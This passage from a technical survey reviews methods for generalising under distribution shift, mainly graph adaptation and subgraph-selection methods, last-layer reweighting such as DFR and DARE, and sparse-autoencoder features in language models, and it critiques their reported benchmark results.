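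The labels "romance film" and "question-and-answer thread" share no meaning that a semantic variable could capture, so the transfer must rely on some structural pattern that happens to correlate with both. Swapping the numbers assigned to the two film genres would make most of the same predictions wrong.

The second test is more sensible. Each graph contains 50 nodes around one user of Twitter, Weibo, the news site Digg or the academic network OAG. The task is to predict whether that user takes an action, such as reposting a message or citing a paper. DGDA scored highest on 11 of the 12 transfers, and its largest lead was 4.6 points, from Weibo to Digg. The exception was Twitter to OAG, where it scored 40.3, behind DIVA (40.7) and UDAGCN (40.4), a graph adaptation method with a domain adversary.

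| Method | Average F1 over 12 transfers | Average F1 with randomly edited graphs added to training |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adversary (DANN) | 42.6 | 42.8 |
| DSR | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| DIVA | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| DGDA without edited graphs | 43.6 | – |
| DGDA without the noise task | – | 43.7 |
| DGDA without the entropy penalty | – | 44.6 |
| DGDA | – | 45.5 |
| Network trained on target labels | 53.1 | – |

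Without the noise task, DGDA does no better than DIVA, so the task accounts for almost all of DGDA's advantage. On images, by contrast, removing HDUVA's residual block made little difference. Adding edited graphs to the training data hardly helped most of the rival methods, although it raised DSR by 1.5 points and made it the best method for transfer from Twitter to OAG.

The noise task may help for a reason unrelated to separation. It also trains the initial feature extractor that all three encoders share. Learning to detect edited edges could therefore improve the features that reach the semantic encoder, even if the residual block removed nothing from it. Training the extractor on the same task without a separate block for the residual would test this.

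Several methods score between 40.0 and 40.4 on many transfers, with almost no variation between runs. If a quarter of the users were active, a classifier that labelled everyone active would have an F1 of exactly 40. Some of these networks may therefore have learned very little, in which case DGDA's score is less than halfway between that of a trivial classifier and that of a network trained on target labels. The comparison also lacks a network trained only on the source labels, so it cannot show that DGDA improves on ordinary training.

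### Two-part codes for individual nodes

*Graphs Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates the variables to create training data. Its method, GLIDER, encodes each node's features as a semantic code and a variation code. It keeps the semantic code, replaces the variation code with a sample from a standard Gaussian, and decodes the pair into altered features. It then adds and removes edges to make several graphs on which the classifier's errors differ as much as possible. Finally, it trains a GNN to keep both the mean and the variance of its error across these graphs low. The GNN receives whole graphs, so GLIDER never predicts from the semantic code alone.

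The first step's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and realistic features but includes no label classifier, so nothing in that step ties the semantic code to the label. The "semantic" code could leave out something the label depends on. Resampling the variation code would then change the correct label while the training label stayed the same.

GLIDER nevertheless beat ordinary training on average. On DBLP, an academic network, it scored 51.8% against 46.5%. A version that altered only the features scored 50.8%, so most of this gain did not depend on editing the edges. WebKB contains web pages from three universities, sorted into five categories. GLIDER averaged 34.8% there, compared with 27.8% for the features-only version and 23.0% for ordinary training. Almost all of GLIDER's gain on WebKB came from one university, Cornell, where accuracy rose from 12.8% to 44.4%. On Wisconsin's pages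 GLIDER scored 14.1%, which is worse than guessing evenly among the five categories.

A second method, *MLDGG* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), uses the split for prediction. It applies the assumptions of CSG to the node codes that a GNN produces, so the semantic variable and the other variation can be correlated. It also learns to revise the graph's edges. It trains both parts by *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that a few further training steps can adapt to a new graph.

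Those further steps use part of the target graph. Their loss includes the label, so MLDGG appears to adapt using labelled nodes from the domain it is then tested on. The table compares MLDGG with ordinary training and with GraphGlow, which learns to revise edges but has no two-part code. "MLDGG-ind" assumes that the two latent variables are independent.

| Training and test data | Ordinary training | GraphGlow | MLDGG-ind |
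|---|---|---|---|
| Other Twitch networks → Twitch | 58.7% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Other Facebook networks → Facebook | 46.7% | 53.4% | 55.9% |
| Other WebKB universities → WebKB | 23.0% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Facebook and WebKB → Twitch | 15.6% | 64.3% | 66.4% |

The 50-point gain over ordinary training in the last row may come partly from how the labels were set up. Twitch has only two classes, so ordinary training's score of 15.6% is far below chance. Tian and colleagues expanded the set of possible labels to train across datasets with different labels, so the ordinary network could predict categories that do not exist on Twitch. A method that adapts to the target graph can quickly learn which categories exist there.

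Oddly, GraphGlow's accuracy on each of the seven Twitch networks was exactly the same no matter which datasets it trained on. The most likely explanation is that it always predicted the most common class. If so, MLDGG's accuracy on Twitch is only one or two points better than always giving the same answer.

The ablations give a better estimate of what the two-part code contributes. Removing the code lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while removing the edge-revising part lowered it by 2 to 3 and removing meta-learning by 8 to 10. But removing the code also removes the reconstruction task, and Tian and colleagues did not test an undivided code trained on the same task.

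### Selecting the piece that determines the label

Some graphs divide naturally into pieces. In a molecule, for example, a small functional group, such as an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, may produce a certain property regardless of the scaffold it is attached to. *Subgraph-selection* methods train one network to pick out such a piece and a second to predict the label from it. They treat the rest of the graph as the domain variable and discard it.

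Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, give this approach a causal basis. In their model, a causal variable $C$ produces the invariant piece $G_c$, and a second variable $S$ produces the spurious piece $G_s$. The domain affects only $S$, and the label $Y$ follows from $C$. The model allows two kinds of link between $S$ and the label:

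- $S$ depends on $C$. For example, chemists might attach a certain group mostly to scaffolds that combine with it easily. Once we know the group, the scaffold adds nothing about the label.
- $S$ depends on $Y$. For example, chemists who find an active molecule might make many variants of it, so that its scaffold becomes common among active molecules. The scaffold then adds information in training that can mislead in a new collection.

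The method, CIGA, looks for the piece that graphs with the same label have most in common:

$$\max\; I(\hat G_c;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat G_c \text{ maximising } I(\hat G_c;\tilde G_c\mid Y),$$

where $\hat G_c$ is the selected piece and $\tilde G_c$ is the piece selected from another training graph with the same label. In practice, contrastive learning pulls the codes of such pieces together. The first version needs to know the size of the invariant piece. The second does without it by also asking the discarded piece to predict the label, though no better than the selected piece does. This stops the selection from growing until it includes the whole graph.

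The accompanying theorem guarantees the best worst-case predictor if the steps that produce the graph are invertible, the training domains are equally large, and

$$H(C\mid Y)\le H(S\mid Y).$$

The last condition is that the causal variable varies no more than the spurious one among graphs with the same label. CIGA needs this because, without domain labels, it can only identify the causal part of a graph as the part that is most consistent across those graphs. If 90% of active molecules share a scaffold but only 80% share the functional group that makes them active, CIGA will select the scaffold.

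Two related methods, DIR and DisC, rely on different assumptions. DIR joins the supposedly invariant piece of one graph to the supposedly spurious piece of another and keeps the first graph's label, which creates new training domains. DisC trains a network to pick up the easiest features first, treats them as spurious, and predicts from what remains. DisC therefore suits cases where the spurious piece is the stronger predictor, while CIGA suits cases where the invariant piece is stronger.

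### What pooled graphs cannot reveal

Because domain labels for graphs are expensive, many methods try to invent or infer them. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves that neither approach can work in general. The proof uses graphs made of two pieces that are independent given a binary label. The invariant piece disagrees with the label at the same rate in every domain, while the spurious piece's rate varies between domains.

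Inventing domains fails when the method starts by misidentifying the invariant piece. Suppose the invariant piece doesn't match the label 25% of the time, and the spurious piece doesn't match it 10% of the time in one domain and 20% in another. If DIR selects the spurious piece as the invariant one, it keeps that piece with its label and attaches random invariant pieces. In the new graphs, the spurious piece still fails to match the label only 15% of the time on average. The invariant piece, which the augmentation was meant to bring out, now fails to match it 50% of the time and so no longer predicts the label.

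Inferring domains can fail even when the training domains are varied enough. Suppose the invariant piece of the graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in each of two equally large domains, while the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Someone who knows the domains can identify the invariant piece because its rate doesn't change. But in the pooled data, both pieces disagree 20% of the time. Swapping their roles gives a different pair of domains with the same pooled data, so any algorithm that receives only the pooled data must fail on at least one of the two pairs.

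Chen and colleagues add two assumptions to rule out such cases. *Variation sufficiency* requires the relation between each spurious piece and the label to differ between at least two training domains. *Variation consistency* requires the same piece to always be the more informative of the two. They describe these as the minimal assumptions for the problem.

The assumptions are necessary, but a small change to the numbers suggests that they are not sufficient.

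| | Piece A disagrees with the label | Piece B disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, A is invariant | 20% in both domains | 5% and 15% |
| Case 2, B is invariant | 15% and 25% | 10% in both domains |
| Pooled data in either case | 20% | 10% |

Both cases meet the two assumptions, because the spurious piece varies and B is always the stronger predictor. But the pooled data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which piece to keep.

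GALA, the method built on these assumptions, first trains an ordinary "assistant" classifier and divides the training graphs into those it classifies correctly and those it doesn't. If the assistant relies on the spurious piece, that piece matches the label in the first group but not in the second. GALA then selects the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. Its theorem has a third condition, that the spurious pieces in the two groups share no information given the label. In the example above, the other two conditions are not enough without this one, and checking it would require knowing which piece is spurious.

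More recently, Qiu, Zou and colleagues proposed a different clue in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025). They argue that the causal piece changes less between domains than any other piece, because a few functional groups recur while the rest of the molecule varies. They also found that a GNN's codes shrink as its inputs move further from the training data. As they randomly rewired a larger share of edges, both code size and accuracy fell. Their method, IDG, therefore selects for pieces with large codes, and they report that it outperforms earlier methods on two benchmarks.

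A piece of a molecule can change little between domains without being causal. A carbon chain present in every molecule would not change, but it would predict nothing, so the criterion of small change has to be used together with the label loss. The criterion can also mislead if the causal piece becomes more or less common, as when one collection contains many more active molecules than another. Qiu and colleagues assume that domains mainly affect the non-causal piece.

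### From motifs to molecules

Synthetic graphs let researchers check whether a method selects the right part of each graph. In a typical task, each graph contains a small *motif*, such as a "house" or a "cycle", attached to a larger base graph. The motif determines the label, but the base is also correlated with the label in training. On six such datasets, CIGA's second version averaged 67.9%, ordinary training 52.2% and DIR 51.1%.

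The main test on molecules is *DrugOOD*, a benchmark for predicting how strongly a molecule acts on a biological target. Its training and test molecules differ in scaffold, size, or assay (the laboratory experiment that produced the measurement). CIGA's gain of almost 16 points on the motifs shrank to about one here. Chen and colleagues report that CIGA's area under the ROC curve was 73.2 against 71.8 for ordinary training on new assays, 69.7 against 68.9 on new scaffolds, and 67.8 against 66.7 on new sizes. DIR scored three to six points below ordinary training on all three splits.

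The GALA experiments used six DrugOOD splits from two kinds of measurement and included more baselines. In the table, the two synthetic columns show how strongly the invariant and spurious pieces are linked to the label. The "selecting network" has the same architecture as the subgraph methods but an ordinary training objective. The oracle is a reference for performance without the harmful shift.

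| Method | Motifs, invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Motifs, invariant 0.7, spurious 0.9 | DrugOOD, average of six splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3 | 42.7 | 70.5 |
| Selecting network, ordinary objective | 83.8 | 38.3 | 69.5 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 39.4 | 55.7 |
| CIGA, first version | 84.0 | 43.6 | 70.8 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 78.4 | 87.4 |

When the invariant piece is the stronger predictor, the special objectives in CIGA and GALA add half a point or less to the selecting network's score, so the architecture explains nearly all of the gain in that column. When the spurious piece is stronger, only GALA does well. DisC should have succeeded there, but Chen and colleagues attribute its failure to discarding too much of what the network had learned.

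GALA closed more than four-fifths of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle on the harder motifs, but only about an eighth on DrugOOD. It still beat ordinary training on all six DrugOOD splits, by 0.8 to 3.8 points, whereas CIGA did worse than ordinary training on three of them and DisC did worse on all six.

The gains are probably smaller on drug data partly because the synthetic tasks are built to match the theory. In those tasks, the motif is a clearly defined part of the graph, and the base has no effect on the true label. A drug's activity may depend on its overall shape, so the scaffold can be part of the cause. A new scaffold is also a new value of the domain variable. The network that selects the functional group was not trained on it and may select the wrong atoms.

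Results were better on another test of changes in graph size, which used two collections of molecules and two of proteins. The score was the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions. CIGA's two versions averaged 0.29 and 0.27, against 0.20 for ordinary training. No method was reliable, though. A classical method that counts local patterns scored 0.39 on one collection of molecules, against CIGA's 0.27, but 0 on both protein collections.

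### Separation learned without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Graph Self-supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, return to codes with several blocks, which they learn before using any labels. Their method, OOD-GCL, has between two and five blocks, or "channels", each with its own GNN layer. Pretraining repeats two steps for each channel:

1. Group the graphs into clusters according to that channel's code.
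2. Within each cluster, train the *other* channels to recognise a graph from a slightly altered copy of it. Penalise differences in this loss between clusters.

All the graphs in a cluster have similar values of the first channel's factor, so duplicating that factor in the other channels does little to tell these graphs apart.

OOD-GCL then trains a linear classifier on labelled graphs and adjusts the encoder in the same stage. The classifier receives every channel, so the method separates factors without deliberately discarding any. According to a theorem, the classifier will give zero weight to all but the invariant factors if those factors determine the label up to random noise. Under that assumption, ordinary training on enough data would also produce a classifier that doesn't use the other factors.

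Li and colleagues compared OOD-GCL with ordinary training and 20 other methods. They used synthetic motifs and coloured digits from *GOOD*, a benchmark for distribution shift on graphs, and molecules from the Open Graph Benchmark. The two molecular tasks were to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier and whether it inhibits HIV, each with one split by scaffold and another by size. Among the other methods, GraphCL uses contrastive pretraining without separate channels, and AIA trains on adversarially altered graphs.

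| Method | Motifs with a changed base | Coloured digits | Molecules, average of four splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 28.6 | 69.0 |
| DIR | 62.1 | 33.2 | 67.4 |
| DisC | 51.1 | 25.0 | 62.6 |
| CIGA | 66.4 | 32.2 | 65.0 |
| GraphCL | 71.3 | 32.8 | 69.3 |
| AIA | 73.6 | 36.4 | 71.2 |
| OOD-GCL | 76.3 | 41.9 | 73.4 |

The three subgraph-selection methods did worse than ordinary training on all four molecular splits and on the motifs with a changed base, the kind of task on which CIGA had gained almost 16 points in its own paper. This shows that CIGA's advantage depends on the setup. The earlier result may still be correct, since the two papers used different datasets and tuning.

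OOD-GCL scored highest on all seven tests. It beat ordinary training by 7.7 points on these motifs, 13.3 on the digits and 3.5 to 4.8 on the molecular splits. The gains on molecules are larger than CIGA's or GALA's on DrugOOD, but the tasks differ, and scores typically varied by two or three points between runs.

Some of the gain could come from pretraining instead of separation. GraphCL provides a partial check, since it also pretrains on unlabelled graphs, and on molecules it barely improved on ordinary training. A closer comparison is an undivided version of OOD-GCL, which scored 71.3 on the motifs and 35.0 on the digits, so the separate channels added 5.0 and 6.9 points. Removing only the penalty on differences between clusters lowered the scores by nearly as much. Li and colleagues did not run these ablations on molecules, so they did not measure how much the separate channels contribute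 there.

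## Is separation needed, or is reweighting enough?

OOD-GCL passes every channel of its code to the final classifier, which weights each one. This suggests a rival explanation for failures under shift. Ordinary training may already learn the semantic features but give them too little weight in the last layer. If so, separating the variables during training would be unnecessary. It would be enough to *reweight* the features, changing how much the classifier relies on each one without removing any.

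### Retraining only the last layer

A typical image classifier has a deep network that computes a list of features and a last layer that computes a weighted sum of them for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which part is at fault when a classifier relies on spurious correlations. They began with Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, each shown on land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. The smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

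Kirichenko and colleagues trained ordinary networks on versions of this dataset, then tested them on birds in natural scenes and on birds against a plain grey background.

| How often the background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, natural scenes | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row never trained on a bird in the "wrong" scene, and it did badly on such images. But it recognised birds almost perfectly with the background removed, so its features did describe the birds. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned those features during pretraining.

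A second experiment avoided pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half: another digit, a garment, or a car or truck. The bottom half determined the label. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier fitted to the same features could still identify the bottom picture if it was a digit or a garment, but not if it was a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the new classifier did almost as well as possible on all three kinds of picture.

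These results led to *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which takes a network trained in the ordinary way and replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged ten such layers, each fitted to a different balanced sample, and tested DFR on two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the spurious cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the label is the logical relation between two sentences and the spurious cue is the presence of words such as "never". In CivilComments, the label is whether a comment is toxic and the spurious cue is a mention of a demographic group.

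| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DFR | Average, ordinary training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they show that DFR loses up to five points of accuracy if nothing shifts. As in the two-cue example, a classifier that relies less on a useful cue loses accuracy while that cue stays reliable. Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data, had similar worst-group accuracy on three of the datasets and was three points higher on MultiNLI.

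Much of DFR's gain comes from the balanced data. Training a whole network on a balanced subset already gave worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out examples are not deliberately balanced. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that held-out features lead to a better decision boundary. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. The methods that had seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

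### Frozen features in a new domain

The test backgrounds in Waterbirds also appear in training, and only their correlation with the label changes. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied domains absent from training. They trained a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer using labelled images from all domains, including the test domain. They call this "cheating", because a real clinic would not have those labels.

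Retraining only the last layer, with access to data from the test domain, beat the best methods without that access by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on every domain, although the gap was about five points on a few domains. The same procedure did much worse on features from a network that had only been pretrained, so training on the source domains had made the features more useful.

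The experiment shows that the frozen features contain enough information to classify images from the test domain. It does not show that this information is semantic, since a classifier fitted with test labels can also use cues that work only in that domain. It also does not show how to find the right weights without those labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method called DARE for finding them. It *whitens* each training domain's features, which means rescaling and rotating them so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then fits one linear classifier to all the domains, constrained so that no domain's average feature vector favours any class. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' transformations. The table gives each method's mean accuracy over held-out domains, calculated from the published results. All the methods fit a linear classifier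 to the same frozen features.

| Dataset | Ordinary fit | Ordinary fit, large domains given less weight | Invariant risk minimisation | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

DARE improved accuracy by up to three points, a small part of the gain from cheating by training on test-domain data. On DomainNet, giving less weight to large domains achieved most of DARE's gain. DARE's constraint also has the same drawback as a domain adversary when infection rates differ between clinics.

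### SCARCE: shrinking directions in a graph code

SCARCE is a method for graphs that reweights features while it trains the encoder. In *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) assume that a core factor, an environment factor and residual variation generate each graph. These correspond to the semantic variable $s$, the domain variable $v$ and the residual variable $r$. However, SCARCE uses a single undivided code $z$ and trains its encoder without class labels.

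The first stage trains a variational autoencoder to reconstruct graphs. A theorem then says that the code must retain both of the first two factors:

$$I(z;s\mid v,r)\ge H(s\mid v,r)-L_{\text{rec}},\qquad I(z;v\mid s,r)\ge H(v\mid s,r)-L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the average reconstruction loss. The proof assumes that changing one factor while holding the others fixed always changes the graph. Anyone who knows the graph, $v$ and $r$ can therefore work out $s$. The uncertainty about $s$ that remains after reading the code then cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the graph, which in turn cannot exceed $L_{\text{rec}}$. The same argument works for $v$.

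An ordinary classifier has no such guarantee. If the environment predicts every training label, an encoder can discard the core factor without increasing its loss. But the theorem is informative only when reconstruction is extremely accurate. A core factor with two values has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so for a graph with 20 nodes and 190 possible edges, the average loss per possible edge would have to be below 0.004. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read either factor from the code.

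Yao and colleagues therefore checked this with DFR on a version of GOOD-Motif where the correlation between the motif and the base graph changes. They trained an ordinary classifier and refitted its last layer on balanced data at several points during training. Without refitting, the classifier's accuracy on the shifted test graphs rose from 35.4% to 73.0% over training. With refitting, it was already 87.5% at epoch 10. An autoencoder trained without labels reached 90.7% at epoch 10 with a last layer fitted in the same way.

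This supports the rival explanation, since the motif was readable long before the original classifier used it well. However, the refitted layer had the advantage of balanced, group-labelled data. Some of the result may also come from the network's architecture, because the encoders needed so little training. Refitting the last layer of an untrained encoder would show how much the architecture contributes.

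In the second stage, an adversary is trained to identify each graph's environment from its code, while the encoder is trained to make the adversary assign every environment the same probability and to keep reconstructing the graph. Yao and colleagues show that, for a fixed linear adversary whose predictions are already nearly even, a training step shrinks the directions the adversary uses and leaves the others unchanged. The more the adversary relies on a direction, the more that direction shrinks. This result only approximates SCARCE's behaviour, because its actual adversary is a small neural network that keeps changing.

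### How shrinking a feature changes its weight

The effect of shrinking depends on *ridge regularisation*, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights in the final classifier. Let $h_u$ be the part of the code along the environment direction and $h_\perp$ the rest. If training multiplies $h_u$ by $\varepsilon$, the classifier's score becomes

$$w_u\,\varepsilon h_u+w_\perp\!\cdot h_\perp .$$

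Define $v_u=\varepsilon w_u$, the effective weight on the original feature. The score is then $v_uh_u+w_\perp\!\cdot h_\perp$, as if nothing had shrunk, but the penalty is

$$\lambda\big(w_u^2+\|w_\perp\|^2\big)=\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon^2}\,v_u^2+\lambda\|w_\perp\|^2 .$$

Shrinking a direction by a factor $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to raising its penalty from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the classifier must double its weight on the direction to use it as much as before, which quadruples the penalty. If $\lambda=0$, there is no penalty for doubling the weight, so the shrinking doesn't change the predictions. If $\lambda>0$, the penalty grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the result approaches deleting the direction.

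The same algebra partly explains why ordinary classifiers rely on spurious features. A feature with five times the spread needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, so its penalty is 25 times smaller. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this advantage by whitening the features jointly before fitting the last layer, which requires no group labels. In their simulation, the spurious feature has five times the spread of the core feature and matches the label 90% of the time in training. Their theorem implies that after whitening, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one. They also report better robustness on standard benchmarks. Whitening should help less, or even hurt, when the core feature has the larger spread, because it then removes a useful advantage.

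### When shrinking hurts

Yao and colleagues analyse a small regression problem in which the outcome is a standard Gaussian. The core feature is the outcome plus noise, and the environment feature is correlated with the outcome in training. They prove that if this correlation disappears at test time, reducing $\varepsilon$ always lowers the error. Their formulas also cover the case where the correlation persists. The table uses a noise variance of 1, a training correlation of 0.9 and $\lambda=0.1$. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

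| Shrinking factor $\varepsilon$ | Error if the correlation disappears | Error if the correlation persists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinking) | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0 (deletion) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without shrinking, the predictor does worse than a constant once the correlation disappears. Shrinking fixes this, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it nearly triples the error if the correlation persists. A moderate $\varepsilon$ gives some protection against the correlation disappearing and adds little error if it persists, which deletion cannot do.

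Shrinking also increases error when the environment direction carries the core signal. In an extreme example where the environment and core directions coincide, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the error from 0.67 to 0.86. For blood cells, this could again happen if infection rates differed between clinics, since the adversary could then use the parasite to help identify the clinic.

### SCARCE's results

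On the same version of GOOD-Motif, Yao and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted a regularised linear classifier to the training labels. SCARCE scored 69.6%, slightly below the 70.1% of RGCL, a contrastive method that tries to preserve the important part of each graph when it alters the rest. RGCL's results varied much more between runs. The autoencoder without the adversary scored 65.9%, so the adversary added 3.7 points. All three scores are far below the 90.7% from refitting on balanced data, though that experiment used a different graph network.

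Under the ridge identity, the adversary's benefit should vanish when regularisation is weak. As Yao and colleagues relaxed the penalty, the gain fell from 3.8 points to zero, but then rose to 1.4 and 2.4 points at the weakest settings. They suggest that the plain autoencoder's classifier was by then exploiting spurious features freely. But a weakly regularised classifier trained on the adversary's code should be able to undo the shrinking and exploit them too. The adversary may therefore have done something the identity does not describe, perhaps removing some information from the code.

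The DrugOOD training molecules had no suitable environment labels, so the researchers grouped the molecules by clustering the codes of another network. They fitted the final classifiers with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels. With six splits, this made 18 settings, and SCARCE had the best score in 17. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve.

| Share of labels | Autoencoder without the adversary | Best rival | SCARCE |
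|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| 10% | 57.0 | 62.6 | 66.3 |
| 20% | 59.3 | 63.9 | 66.6 |

The adversary adds a large 7 to 9 points here, but it is less clear that shrinking explains the gain. The classifiers received standardised codes, and rescaling each coordinate to unit variance can undo much of the shrinking. The GOOD-Motif experiment avoided this by using the same fixed scale for every encoder. The clusters also may not correspond to any real domain, and a test with randomly assigned clusters would show whether their content matters.

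All the methods compared with SCARCE on DrugOOD learned their codes without labels, so the comparison does not show whether SCARCE beats ordinary supervised training. OOD-GCL, which had the best results on every test in its own paper, averaged between 57 and 59 here and did worse than the simpler GraphCL at every share of labels tested.

### Sparse features in language models

Language models provide another test of whether separated features predict better under shift. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so a classifier that uses a few relevant features would ignore everything else, much as DIVA's classifier ignores stain colour.

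*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares SAE features with the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The SAE classifier was a logistic regression on the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. Eight tasks had shifted test sets. Some used translated text, some used altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two used harder versions of grammar and logic tests. Under these shifts, logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the SAE classifier.

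The researchers considered two explanations. The selected features might be spurious, or they might be relevant but fail to detect the concept in its new form. To test the first, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance and then removed the lower-ranked ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the area under the curve by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

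The second explanation fits one task especially well, in which the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an area under the curve of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French text because it did not respond to the French translation. The feature represented the English phrase instead of the concept, so isolating it made the classifier generalise worse. The raw activations presumably contained other information that worked in both languages.

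These results are evidence against current SAEs more than against separation in general. In synthetic data with known features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). SAEs can also lose information that is easily read from the original representation. On a small image dataset, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation, against 0.897 and 0.752 for the best combinations of features from two kinds of SAE. The linear classifier received more label supervision, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

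*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. For example, an SAE might reveal that a classifier depends on a cue nobody had thought to check. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find such a cue in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. However, they could also find it with ordinary logistic regression.

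### What reweighting needs

DFR needs data in which the spurious correlation is absent. To balance blood cells by tint and diagnosis, someone has to measure the tint and find enough dark infected cells and pale uninfected ones. Balancing by patient is impossible in the full malaria collection, because the 50 healthy patients have no infected cells. DARE and SCARCE avoid the balanced set but need domain labels or a substitute for them. Whitening needs neither a balanced set nor domain labels, but it relies on spurious features having the larger spread.

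A balanced set also corrects only for the cues used to balance it. Neither balancing by tint nor DIVA's patient labels would protect against a much blurrier microscope. A clinic that can label a few of its own cells could refit the last layer on those cells instead, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment suggests this would work well.

Reweighting also requires that a linear classifier can extract the semantic features, which is a weaker requirement than giving each factor its own coordinates. But *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that even this weaker requirement can fail when a network encodes more factors than its code has dimensions. A linear classifier can then fit familiar combinations of factors well and fail badly on new ones, even if the label depends linearly on the factors.

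No choice of weights can restore a feature that the network never learned, as with the cars and trucks in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. They found a milder case when they tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape than on texture. When texture and shape conflicted in a picture, the original network classified by shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

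Networks can discard important attributes before the last layer, but sometimes an earlier layer still contains them. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

If no layer has the feature, the encoder must be trained differently, and a reconstruction task like DIVA's encourages it to keep information that the training labels do not require. One could test whether this helps by fitting the same balanced last layer to an ordinary encoder and to DIVA's semantic encoder, using data in which tint predicts nearly every diagnosis. If DIVA's encoder did better, the difference would have to come from the features, because the reweighting method would be the same for both.
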